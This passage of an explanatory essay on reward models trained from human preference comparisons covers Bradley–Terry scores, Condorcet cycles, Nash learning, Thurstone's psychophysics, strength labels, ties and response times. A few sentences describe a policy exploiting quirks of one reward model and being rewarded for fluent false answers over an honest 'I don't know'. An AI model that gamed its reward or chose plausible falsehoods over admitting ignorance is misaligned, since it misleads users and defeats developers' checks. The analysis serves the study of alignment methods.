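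Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible scores, including a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features and the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a suitable limit on its weights. Their examples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible: 4 for a polynomial of degree 1, 8 for degree 2 and 14 for degree 3. The proofs don't show that datasets with this problem are common, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* likewise stresses that its results are theoretical.

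Halpern and colleagues concede that unanimity is unlikely in practice, but argue that reversing a unanimous preference is still serious because it ignores the strongest agreement raters can show. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity is more realistic when the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each used to rank the responses. A reversal would then give the higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful.

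Taking majority votes before training doesn't help. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that every method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair, and must return a weighted sum of features, reverses a unanimous preference on some dataset. The paper's own method explicitly rules out such reversals, then follows Copeland's rule as closely as the features allow. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry model and also accepts data with Condorcet cycles. Hollender and Kraiczy propose keeping the usual loss and changing the data. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear scores respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses are all equally large and point equally often in every direction. Real pairs of responses are far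 from meeting this condition, but developers could get closer by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

### Predicting preferences without scores

One response to a bad fit is to keep the scores and replace the logistic curve. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the curve that turns their differences into probabilities. This could improve predictions in tests on football, baseball and tennis results. It would also fit the example with rates of 75%, 75% and 80%, since a curve can give 75% for a gap of 1 and 80% for a gap of 2.

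No rising curve from score gaps to predicted majorities can reproduce a Condorcet cycle, because the majorities don't rank the responses in a consistent order. Xing's reversal example can't be reproduced either. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is wider than the gap between B and C, so any rising curve must predict at least as large a majority for A over C as for B over C. The actual majorities are 59.9% for A over C and 88.1% for B over C.

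A general preference model takes both responses together and returns the probability p that a rater prefers the first, instead of scoring each response separately. The only requirement is that swapping the responses changes p to 1 − p, so the model can represent any cycle. The drawback is that individual responses no longer have scores that a policy could maximise.

Nash learning trains a policy on these probabilities directly. Halpern and colleagues describe it as a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when raters prefer its response. The solution is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. In practice, developers approximate it by training a policy against its own earlier versions, with a KL penalty for both players.

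If one response beats every other by majority, the solution without the penalty is always to write that response. Nash learning would therefore choose A both in the five-rater example and in Xing's, where the Bradley–Terry scores favour B. In a cycle, the solution is a mixture. Suppose that 90% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A:

| Response | Average win rate against the other two | How often the Nash policy writes it |
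|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 1/6 |
| B | 35% | 1/6 |
| C | 50% | 2/3 |

Bradley–Terry scores rank A first because a large majority of raters prefer it to B. A policy trained on those scores without a penalty would write only A, even though most raters prefer C to A. The Nash policy writes C most often, and no alternative beats it more than half the time. It may give different answers to someone who asks the same question twice, which is reasonable for a matter of taste but less so for a question about medicine or law.

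Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't affect the Nash solution, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change it, however close the copy is. A general preference model also still learns only what raters choose. If an attractive format leads 65% of them to pick the worse of two responses, as in the earlier example of a default, the model would correctly predict that 65%, and a policy trained on it by Nash learning without a penalty would always write the worse response.

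## Whether the score measures quality

It is natural to read a higher score as a sign of a better response. Since the Bradley–Terry loss has no term for quality, this reading depends on an argument about how raters choose. The argument has five premises:

1. Raters choose according to the quality they perceive.
2. Perceived quality tracks actual quality.
3. Raters are more likely to choose the better response when the difference in quality is larger.
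4. The same curve relates this difference to the probability of a choice in every pair.
5. One number can capture a response's quality.

Let q(x, y) be the actual quality of response y to prompt x. If perceived quality rises in a straight line with q, apart from random errors, and the shared curve is the logistic function, then the log-odds for every pair are proportional to the difference in q. The best-fitting score is

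r(x, y) = k · q(x, y) + c(x)

where k is an unknown positive constant and c(x) is the arbitrary constant for the prompt. The score then measures quality much as a thermometer measures temperature, except that its zero point can change from one prompt to the next.

The scores can rank responses correctly under weaker assumptions. Suppose the shared curve is any increasing function F of the difference in quality, and raters compare every response with the same pool of alternatives. A response's Borda score is then the average of F(q(x, y) − q(x, z)) over the alternatives z, which rises with q(x, y). Unrestricted Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda order, so better responses get higher scores.

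But the same curve has to relate quality difference to the probability of being chosen in every pair. In Xing's example of uneven attention, most raters chose the better response in every pair, yet the best response got only the second-highest score.

### A typo and a dosage error

In an invented example, raters see two pairs of answers to a medical question and pick one answer from each pair. The answers in the first pair are identical except that one contains a typo, and 95% of raters prefer the answer without it. In the second pair, one answer gives ten times the correct dose of a drug, and 55% of raters prefer the correct answer. If raters who miss a flaw choose at random, then 90% of all raters noticed the typo and only 10% noticed the dosage error.

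The typo produces a score gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and the dosage error a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The typo therefore lowers an answer's score almost 15 times as much as the dosage error, although the dosage error could kill someone. The gaps reflect how easily raters detect each flaw rather than how serious it is.

Both gaps still have the right sign, so someone who uses the scores to choose within either pair will pick the better answer. The order is wrong when each answer has one of the two flaws. Suppose answer P has only the typo and answer Q has only the dosage error. A reward model that subtracts 2.94 for the typo and 0.20 for the dosage error scores Q higher by 2.74.

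Asking raters to compare P and Q directly would not fix this. Suppose that noticing one flaw doesn't affect the chance of noticing the other, and that the 10% of raters who notice the dosage error all choose P. Of the other 90%, nine in ten notice the typo and choose Q, and the rest guess, which gives P another 4.5% of the choices. Q gets the remaining 85.5%.

The harm from this depends on what the policy can write. An answer with neither flaw has the highest score, and with a KL coefficient of 0.1, even a score gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of the correct dose by 7.4. The danger is greater when the policy can't easily avoid both flaws, or when developers choose among a few existing answers.

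Better detection helps, but it doesn't make the gap measure how important a flaw is. If reference books helped 90% of raters notice the dosage error, its gap would rise to 2.94, the same as the typo's. If every rater noticed both flaws, both gaps would grow without limit.

### When raters share a mistake

Sun and colleagues conclude that, with enough labels, a Bradley–Terry reward model converges to the real reward up to an additive constant. Their proof assumes that a true utility exists and that raters are as likely to err in favour of one response as the other, so the response that raters as a whole prefer is the better one.

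A bias that most raters share, such as a preference for attractive formatting, doesn't cancel in this way. The reward model can predict raters' choices perfectly and still rank a worse response above a better one if the bias favors the worse response by more than the difference in quality. Random clicks are less harmful because they don't change the order of responses that were compared directly.

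Suppose a user asks an obscure historical question. One answer is a fluent account with a crucial date wrong, and the other is an honest "I don't know". If 90% of raters can't spot the error and prefer the fluent account, it scores 2.20 higher. That gap correctly describes the raters' choices, but anyone who values honesty over fluency would rank the answers the other way round. A stronger push towards high scores favours the correct answer in the dosage example, but it favours the false one here. At λ = 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds of the model writing the false account rather than "I don't know" by about 3.5 billion.

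Bai and colleagues mostly let their raters interpret helpfulness as they saw fit. They did not focus on honesty because they believed other techniques might train it more efficiently and effectively than human feedback alone. Training on human choices still improved their larger models' results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Raters therefore often approve of true answers, but their approval conflicts with the truth most where they can't check the facts.

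A preference can also be hard to interpret when no answer is false. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to produce conversations with high-quality assistant responses. Crowdworkers preferred the responses of the team's best model to the writers' about 57% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.28. If the gap measures quality, the model's responses were slightly better than the writers'. The researchers advised caution and said the result might not represent real-world tasks.

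A second reward model can serve as a check on the first, but it doesn't expose mistakes they share if their labels come from the same pool. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies on one model's scores while also scoring the responses with the other. The two models agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher average scores than the other. This test can reveal that a policy is exploiting quirks of one half of the data. But if most raters prefer fluent false answers, both halves contain that preference and both models learn it.

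### Equally noticeable differences

Psychophysicists, who study how sensations depend on physical stimuli, have long asked whether a difference that people detect often must also be large. Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), which gave the field its name, starts from Weber's law. Under this law, the smallest increase people notice is roughly a constant fraction of the stimulus. Someone who can just distinguish 100 grams from 105 should just be able to distinguish 1,000 grams from 1,050.

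Fechner treated equal relative increases in a stimulus as equal increases in sensation. If S is the sensation, R the stimulus and k a constant, a small increase is

dS = k · dR/R

Adding up these increases from the weakest stimulus that a person can feel, R₀, gives

S = k · ln(R/R₀)

Going from 100 to 110 grams therefore adds as much sensation as going from 1,000 to 1,100 grams.

Critics such as the philosopher Franz Brentano denied that equally noticeable increases must be equally large. A small addition to a weak sensation might be just as noticeable as a large addition to a strong one. Suppose that each noticeable step increases a sensation by 5% of its current strength. The first step then adds 5% of the original sensation and the twentieth adds 13%, whereas all steps are equal on Fechner's scale. An observer would notice the same increases equally often under either account, so data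 on what people notice can't settle the dispute.

Fechner's reply to the critics, translated as *My own viewpoint on mental measurement (1887)*, relied on evidence that people can compare the sizes of differences directly. Astronomers had sorted stars by eye into classes that looked equally far apart in brightness. Others later measured the light and found that neighbouring classes differed by equal ratios, as Weber's law would predict. In bisection experiments, people adjusted the brightness of a surface until it seemed to lie midway between two others.

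Fechner also accepted that two sensations can differ without anyone perceiving the difference. Dzhafarov and Colonius have since defended the derivation of the logarithmic law as valid. They say critics misinterpreted it, partly because Fechner wrote unclearly.

Fechner's best evidence came from judgments of whether the difference in one pair was as large as the difference in another. Raters who only pick the better of two answers don't make that judgment, so it isn't available for training a reward model. Ordinary comparison labels show only how often raters choose each response, and Fechner's critics thought that kind of evidence was insufficient.

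Each specimen of handwriting has an average perceived excellence, and people's perceptions vary around that average. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) showed that differences noticed equally often are equal only if this variation, which he called the discriminal dispersion, is the same for every specimen.

The paper gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, whose dispersions are in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2.25. B is 1 unit better than A, and C is 1.5 units better than B. If the perceptions are normally distributed and independent, the share of people who prefer B to A is

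Φ(1/√(1² + 1.5²)) = Φ(0.555) = 71%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share who prefer C to B is Φ(1.5/√(1.5² + 2.25²)), which is also 71%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two pairs would give both a gap of 0.90, although one difference is half as large again as the other.

The model's fit would hardly reveal the mistake. Two gaps of 0.90 imply that 85.8% of people prefer C to A, the true share in this example is 84.5%, and it would take thousands of labels on that pair to tell the two figures apart. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone calls the unit of such scales "frankly subjective" and says the method still provides formal checks of internal consistency. Here the scale almost passes such a check even though its spacing is wrong.

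Unequal dispersions can also make equal differences in quality look unequal. Thurstone expected that if B and C were better than A by the same amount but people disagreed much more about C, perhaps 90–95% of people would prefer B to A and only 70–80% would prefer C to A. The first range corresponds to a gap of 2.2 to 2.9 between Bradley–Terry scores, and the second to a gap of 0.8 to 1.4.

Thurstone thought it was probably safe to assume equal dispersions for lifted weights, which look alike, but that equal dispersions were unlikely for English compositions. Chatbot responses are much more like compositions than weights. Developers could estimate a separate dispersion for each response, and *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* offers a criterion for deciding when this is necessary. But Thurstone calculated that this requires at least five specimens, each compared many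 times with all the others, even if the correlation between perceptions is the same for every pair. Most responses in preference datasets appear in only one comparison. The normal-distribution version of distributional preference learning uses Thurstone's formula with zero correlation and estimates the dispersions by pooling similar responses.

Even separate dispersions would not describe the dosage error well. Thurstone assumed that a group's perceptions are normally distributed unless prejudices split the group "in some curious way". The dosage error splits raters into a few who see a terrible answer and many who see nothing wrong. If the error lowers perceived quality by 100 units for the 10% who notice it, and the typo lowers it by 1 unit for the 90% who notice it, the average perceived losses are 10 and 0.9. These averages would rank the flaws correctly, but the raters' choices don't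 reveal them.

In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone explains that the proportions in his method count similar judgments rather than correct ones, because qualities such as excellence have no objective standard to check a judgment against. A judgment about a drug dose can be checked against such a standard, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't use it.

### Several qualities in one number

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone first requires specifying what people are to compare. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value* (1929), he adds that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object. A single measurement can't completely describe a person, any more than "merely counting the number of its legs" can completely describe a table.

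Response quality has many attributes, including accuracy, clarity, tone and safety. One number can still be enough if people agree on how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Suppose response E scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while response F scores 0 and 0.5. If overall quality is a weighted average of the two scores, E is better when helpfulness has more than about 43% of the weight, and F is better when it has less. If one response were better on both attributes, it would rank higher whatever the weights.

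Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict in practice. A polite refusal, for instance, is harmless but gives the user no help. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly to judge one did much worse than chance at judging the other.

Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned to favour help with ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones, and larger models did both better. A single score can therefore reflect different priorities for different prompts. But those priorities come from the labels and how developers mix them, so reward models trained on different mixtures could rank the same responses differently. These rankings can measure quality only after someone has decided how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

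### When only the order has to be right

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that developers can do without the Bradley–Terry model because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. They call this property order consistency. For any two responses with true utilities u₁ and u₂, the scores r₁ and r₂ must satisfy

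(r₁ − r₂) · (u₁ − u₂) > 0

Any increasing transformation of the true utility meets this condition, so the spacing between scores doesn't matter. Sun and colleagues assume only that a rater has at least a 50% chance of choosing the better response, and that this chance rises with the utility difference along the same curve for all pairs.

They propose training an ordinary classifier instead, which predicts from a single response whether that response won its comparison. Its score is the log-odds of winning against a random alternative. In the earlier example with five raters, a classifier with unlimited data would turn the win rates of 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C into scores of 0.85, 0.41 and −1.39. The Bradley–Terry scores have the same order, because both methods rank responses by average win rate. If one method ranks such responses better, it must therefore be because it works better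 with limited data or a restricted network.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 training runs. Six versions of the Gemma and Llama 3 language models generated responses to prompts from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing "golden" reward model replaced the raters, and its scores served as the true utilities. The researchers drew labels with probability σ(β × utility difference) and varied β so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses and measured the improvement in the golden score.

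With 40,000 labels, Bradley–Terry models did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers lost less performance as errors became more common. At β = 1, the classifiers were consistently better with 5,000 to 40,000 labels. The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so fitting the correct model of the raters did not guarantee the best selection of responses.

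These experiments assume most of what would need to be shown to treat the score as a measure of quality. The simulated raters see the true utility, make errors according to the same curve on every pair, and judge by a single number. They have no shared preference for fluent falsehoods, and they don't overlook a dosage error more often than a typo. The results help developers choose between training methods when these assumptions hold, but they don't test the assumptions.

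Sun and colleagues also prove that a reward model which agrees with the labels often enough must mostly have the correct order. The guarantee is weak when raters make mistakes. If the reward model agrees with at least a share 1 − δε of labels, the theorem puts the share of correctly ordered pairs at no less than

1 − 4ε − δ − κ

where κ is the share of pairs on which raters aren't reliable enough. For a given share of disagreement, e = δε, the best choice is δ = 4ε, which turns the guarantee into 1 − 4√e − κ. With 5% disagreement, this is at most 11%, worse than guessing. To guarantee 90%, the reward model could disagree with no more than one label in 1,600. The argument from the shared curve gives a much stronger result for unlimited data, since it puts every response in the correct order even when raters are often wrong.

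The researchers also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, and found that reward models trained on them selected better responses. The benefit was largest when the two responses to the same prompt were similar. They created such similar pairs by taking the middle two of ten responses, but randomly drawn pairs had score differences about as small. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more, so the simulated raters make fewer mistakes.

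Human raters may not get the same benefit. They would have to decide, for example, whether a poem answers its prompt better than an explanation of a tax rule answers a different one. The golden reward model always provides two scores to subtract, but if it was itself fitted to comparisons within prompts, the difference includes an arbitrary constant.

Labelling pairs with large differences in utility helps raters order the responses correctly but makes the score gaps harder to estimate. In Sun and colleagues' bound, the error in a score gap is the error in the predicted probability divided by about p(1 − p), so the same error in probability produces a gap error about five times as large at p = 95% as at p = 50%. The researchers recommend comparing responses with fairly similar utilities to estimate the gaps.

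Sun and colleagues tested only best-of-n sampling, which depends on the order of the scores but not their size. They chose it partly because reinforcement learning in every run would have taken too much computing power. Their claim that an increasing transformation of the scores doesn't affect optimisation is correct for best-of-n sampling, but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

### Four readings of the score

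The score can be read as the utility of a noisily rational rater, as a prediction of approval, as the result of a vote, or simply as a ranking. If all five premises hold with a logistic curve, the readings are compatible. The gap is then proportional to the difference in quality and also equals the log-odds of approval, and the Borda order is the order of quality. The readings lead to different decisions when a premise fails, as with the dosage error:

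| Reading of the score | What the gap of 0.20 means | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of a noisy rater | The correct answer is slightly more useful | Work on pairs with wider gaps first |
| Predicted approval | 55% of raters choose the correct answer | Ask a pharmacist why so few raters prefer it |
| Result of a vote | The correct answer narrowly wins | Consider letting pharmacists decide |
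| Ranking only | The correct answer is better | Select it and ignore the size of the gap |

The utility reading is most reasonable when raters can see everything that matters and find all the pairs about equally hard to judge. Comparisons between two summaries of a short post that the raters have read may come close to meeting these conditions. The utility reading also gives developers the most information, because the sizes of the score gaps then show which improvements are worth more. However, it leads to the worst advice in the table for the dosage error.

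Reading the score as predicted approval doesn't require any of the premises about quality. This reading remains correct for the fluent false answer, provided the reward model is calibrated for such pairs. But to justify training a policy to maximise the score, developers also need an argument that approval is a good guide to what they want for the prompts in question.

Suppose raters split 55 to 45 over how a chatbot should answer a political question. If the score measures utility, the two answers are almost equally good and the choice hardly matters. If the score is instead the result of a vote, developers have to decide whose votes count, or whether the chatbot should present both views. Someone who looks only at the ranking would choose the majority's answer for everyone.

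The readings also need different tests. For a ranking, developers only need to test accuracy, but for a prediction of approval they also need to test calibration. For the vote reading, they need to check who supplied the labels and which responses those people compared. None of these tests would detect the preference for the false historical answer if the test labels came from raters who couldn't spot the wrong date. To detect it, developers need labels from someone who has checked the facts.

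## Feedback that records how much better a response is

A comparison label records which response a rater chose, but not how strongly the rater preferred it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that learns only which response is better for each prompt can always select the model its developer would most prefer. Developers can ask raters how strong their preferences are, or infer this from ties, raters' response times or several answers by the same person, but each approach needs its own assumptions.

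### Why choices can't settle trade-offs between prompts

The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both points, but one cares more about the medical answer and the other about the poem. Their comparison labels are identical, so any training method gives both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

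These trade-offs arise because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began.

The theorem assumes that labels contain no errors. If raters instead followed the Bradley–Terry model with the same rationality on every pair, the relative sizes of utility differences could be inferred from how often they chose each response, even across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum reject this solution because raters may agree just as strongly about a trivial flaw as about a dangerous one. They also report that the preference strengths people state don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes logistic errors on each pair but doesn't restrict how utility differences vary between pairs.

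### Asking raters for a price

Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Nobody actually paid. The raters said that naming a price took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing. The researchers propose dividing each rater's prices by that rater's standard deviation, and fitting the scores with the loss

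loss = (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

where w is the price for moving from response y to response y′. The best-fitting gap for a pair is the average price, not a log-odds. In their example, one model fixes a medical error worth 100, while another makes two improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but the first has the higher total.

Average prices could also correct the ranking of the typo and the dosage error, because the few raters who notice the wrong dose would pay far more to remove it than the others would pay to remove the typo.

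With enough accurate prices, the scores match utility except for one positive factor shared by all prompts and an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Neither affects which model has the highest average utility. But this requires money to have a constant value to each rater, stated prices to match real ones, and the raters' priorities to match the developer's. Dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation stops richer raters from counting for more, but it also removes real differences in how much people care.

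To test whether prices help, the researchers asked people which of two whole models they preferred when the models differed on only three prompts. A version of DPO trained on prices favoured the model people preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the version with prices was right in 92% of those.

In a simulation, a reward model supplied exact utility differences, and training on them gave a 50% higher average reward than training on choices alone. This is a best case because real prices contain errors. With human labels, the methods with and without prices favoured the better response about equally often in held-out pairs (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each pair by its price raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The method with prices did worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%), as one would expect if it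 gave up small improvements for larger ones.

### Strength labels in the loss

A simpler option is to ask whether the chosen response is slightly better or much better. For Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, the developers subtracted a margin m from the score gap:

margin loss = −ln σ(gap − m)

According to *Beyond Binary Preferences*, they tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for responses that were significantly, moderately, slightly and negligibly better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm:

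scaled loss = −m · ln σ(gap)

They used 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Suppose a rater calls a response much better and the reward model already scores it 1.5 higher:

| Loss | Calculation | Value | Force widening the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −ln σ(1.5) | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Margin | −ln σ(1.5 − 3) | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Scaled | −3 · ln σ(1.5) | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The margin loss produces the largest gradient because the reward gap is still 1.5 short of the margin. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the label three times.

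These changes also alter what the score gap estimates. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A, and that both losses use strengths of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better":

| What the raters say | Plain gap | Margin gap | Scaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say "slightly better" | 1.39 | 2.15 | 1.39 |
| All say "much better" | 1.39 | 4.10 | 1.39 |
| A's supporters say "much better", B's say "slightly better" | 1.39 | 4.11 | 2.48 |

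Under the scaled loss, the best-fitting gap for a single pair is

gap = ln(total strength of the votes for A / total strength of the votes for B)

Weighting each comparison by its stated strength produces a weighted vote. If everyone states the same strength, the reward gap is the same whether that strength is "slightly better" or "much better". If stated strengths are proportional to utility differences, the response with the higher average utility gets the higher reward. In the college chatbot example, 20% of users gain 10 units from information about a grant and 80% lose 1 unit, so the gap is ln(2/0.8), or 0.92 in favour of including it. But if the scale stops at 3, the gap is ln(0.6/0.8), or −0.29, which again favours the majority's preference for leaving it out.

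The margin loss widens the reward gap when raters state stronger preferences, but the gap no longer predicts their choices. A gap of 4.10 would ordinarily mean that 98% of raters prefer A, but here only 80% do. If raters split 55 to 45 and all say "much better", the margin loss gives a gap of 1.55, which is wider than the gap for an 80% majority without the margin. The gap combines how many raters agree with how strong their preferences are, and its size depends on the margins that the developers chose.

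Wang and colleagues compared the losses using 70-billion-parameter reward models. Three to five people judged each pair and also rated each response separately, so the team could compare training on preferences with regression on ratings, which fits scores directly to the marks. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training method | Starting from a language model | Starting from the helpfulness regression model |
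|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | – |

The best version of each approach did about equally well. The benchmark has 2,985 tasks, so differences of about a point may partly be due to chance. Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores. Policies trained by DPO with the three losses had nearly identical win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts: 52.8% for plain, 52.6% for margin and 52.9% for scaled.

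Strength labels can also be unreliable. Before training, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then dropped pairs for which these three still differed widely or averaged near zero. This raised a measure of agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88, but also removed disagreement that the log-odds would have reflected. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 judgements after three days and favoured the same response only 68% of the time. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested reward models only on the "much better" ones.

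### Learning where "much better" begins

*Beyond Binary Preferences* argues that the margin and scaled losses don't model how a rater decides between "better" and "much better". It replaces hand-picked numbers for preference strength with ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories. In this model, a rater perceives the gap between the two responses' scores plus a logistic error, and thresholds divide the range of perceived gaps into categories. Training learns the thresholds together with the scores.

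Suppose that the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and that A scores 1 higher than B:

| Label | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | σ(1 − 2) | 26.9% |
| A slightly better | σ(1 − 0.5) − σ(1 − 2) | 35.4% |
| About equal | σ(1 + 0.5) − σ(1 − 0.5) | 19.5% |
| B slightly better | σ(1 + 2) − σ(1 + 0.5) | 13.5% |
| B much better | 1 − σ(1 + 2) | 4.7% |

If raters can't declare a tie and the middle threshold is zero, the gap is again the log-odds of preferring A. The strength labels help make the estimate of the gap more precise. They can also keep the estimate finite when every rater prefers A, as long as some say "slightly better" and others "much better".

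The scores are still measured relative to the size of the raters' errors. Doubling the utilities, the thresholds and the errors would leave every probability the same, so strength labels can't separate utility from rationality. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that if every gap falls in the right category, the scores and thresholds can grow together without limit unless developers add a penalty. Using the same thresholds for all raters also assumes that they mean the same thing by "much better".

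On held-out data, the method predicted the stated strength to within one level about 85% of the time.

### Rating each response separately

With absolute ratings, a rater judges each response on its own. A score fitted to the ratings by squared error estimates the average rating, so the ratings determine its level for every prompt. Wang and colleagues used a helpfulness scale from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). Their best Bradley–Terry model gave benchmark responses scores between −33.5 and 2.7, which have no such meaning. They therefore recommend ratings for filtering data with a fixed cut-off.

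A rating depends on how the rater uses the scale, so a strict rater may give a 2 where a lenient one gives a 3. In a comparison, one person judges both responses, so constant strictness or leniency cancels out. In ratings, it affects the score unless developers average over many raters or estimate each rater's habit. Ratings are also coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, Wang and colleagues' raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

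Squared error also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. Ordinal regression avoids this assumption during training, but it can return when developers compute the score. WildReward, the reward model trained on users' satisfaction, estimates the probability that satisfaction exceeds each level and adds the results:

score = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. This is the expected level, so it again counts all steps as equal.

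The quality of a rating depends on the standard the rater used. Peng and colleagues found that users often complained when a chatbot correctly refused an unsafe request. They corrected 572 labels affected by this in a dataset of about 186,000. Without those corrections, the smaller model's accuracy on prompts that called for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

Developers can combine a few ratings with many comparisons. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each possible score, and labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" tie the scores to an absolute standard. Adding these labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than a percentage point. However, the benchmarks mainly test whether the model ranks responses correctly, so they would hardly detect more accurate absolute scores.

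In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two outputs, a Bradley–Terry score and a set of predicted ratings. When they used it to select responses to prompts unlike its training data, a larger reward model scored the selected responses higher than those chosen by existing methods. The Bradley–Terry output alone did about as well as the average of both outputs, so developers can benefit from training on ratings and still have a score in logits. The average is harder to interpret because it adds logits to rating points.

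### Allowing ties

The plain Bradley–Terry model has no place for a rater who finds two responses equally good. The Rao–Kupper model (1967) adds a threshold, α, that a perceived difference must exceed before the rater chooses:

P(A preferred) = σ(gap − α)

P(B preferred) = σ(−gap − α)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes this as a shifted Bradley–Terry curve, and it is also ordinal regression with three categories. Davidson's model (1970) instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

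P(A preferred) : P(tie) : P(B preferred) = s_A : ν√(s_A · s_B) : s_B

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that this way of modelling ties keeps Luce's axiom. The odds of A over B remain s_A/s_B, so the gap equals the log-odds among raters who express a preference, which is not true of the gap in the Rao–Kupper model.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A, 20% prefer B and 20% call it a tie:

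| Treatment of ties | Gap |
|---|---|
| Davidson's model, or dropping the ties | 1.10 |
| Rao–Kupper model | 0.90 |
| Forced choice, with undecided raters guessing | 0.85 |

Scores from datasets that treat ties differently are not on the same scale. Wang and colleagues did not let raters call two responses equally good, because they wanted raters to look harder for differences. This can produce more useful choices, but it also records a preference in some cases where the rater had none.

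Ties can distinguish a pair that everyone finds equal from one where raters have firm preferences but split evenly. But the score gap is zero in both cases, so a model that uses the same α or ν for every pair loses this information. A tie also doesn't show whether the rater compared the responses carefully and found them equal or missed a difference between them.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when the options differ more. *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper, uses this regularity to infer preferences. It assumes that response time falls as the utility difference at the moment of choice grows. This difference can vary between occasions for one person or between members of a group.

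Under this assumption, A is chosen within one second exactly when the difference in A's favour exceeds some amount, and the same amount applies to B. If fast choices of A outnumber fast choices of B at every time limit, the average utility difference must favour A, whatever the distribution of errors. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors in the difference are symmetric. According to *Time will tell*, this assumption leads to false conclusions about preferences when it is wrong.

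The college grant example would fail this test. If the minority of students who need the grant choose quickly and the others slowly, the fastest choices favour including the information, while the full set favours leaving it out. The response times show that the minority has stronger preferences, but measuring how much stronger requires a curve that converts seconds into utility.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gets such a curve from the drift-diffusion model of decision-making. Evidence accumulates at an average rate μ, the utility difference, with random fluctuations. The rater chooses A when the total reaches +½ and B when it reaches −½. On average, the final total equals the rate multiplied by the time, so

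μ = average final total / average response time

Response times can distinguish populations that produce the same labels, such as the earlier two pairs of raters, one with log-odds of 5 and 0 and the other with 50 and −0.03. In a drift-diffusion model with fluctuations of standard size, the pairs' average response times are 0.174 and 0.130 units. Dividing separately for each rater and then averaging gives the correct values of 2.5 and 25. Dividing the pooled figures gives 1.4 and 1.9, because raters with weak preferences respond slowly and so contribute more of the total time. Developers would therefore need several responses from each rater. The model also assumes that everyone requires the same amount of evidence before responding, so a hasty rater would appear to have strong preferences.

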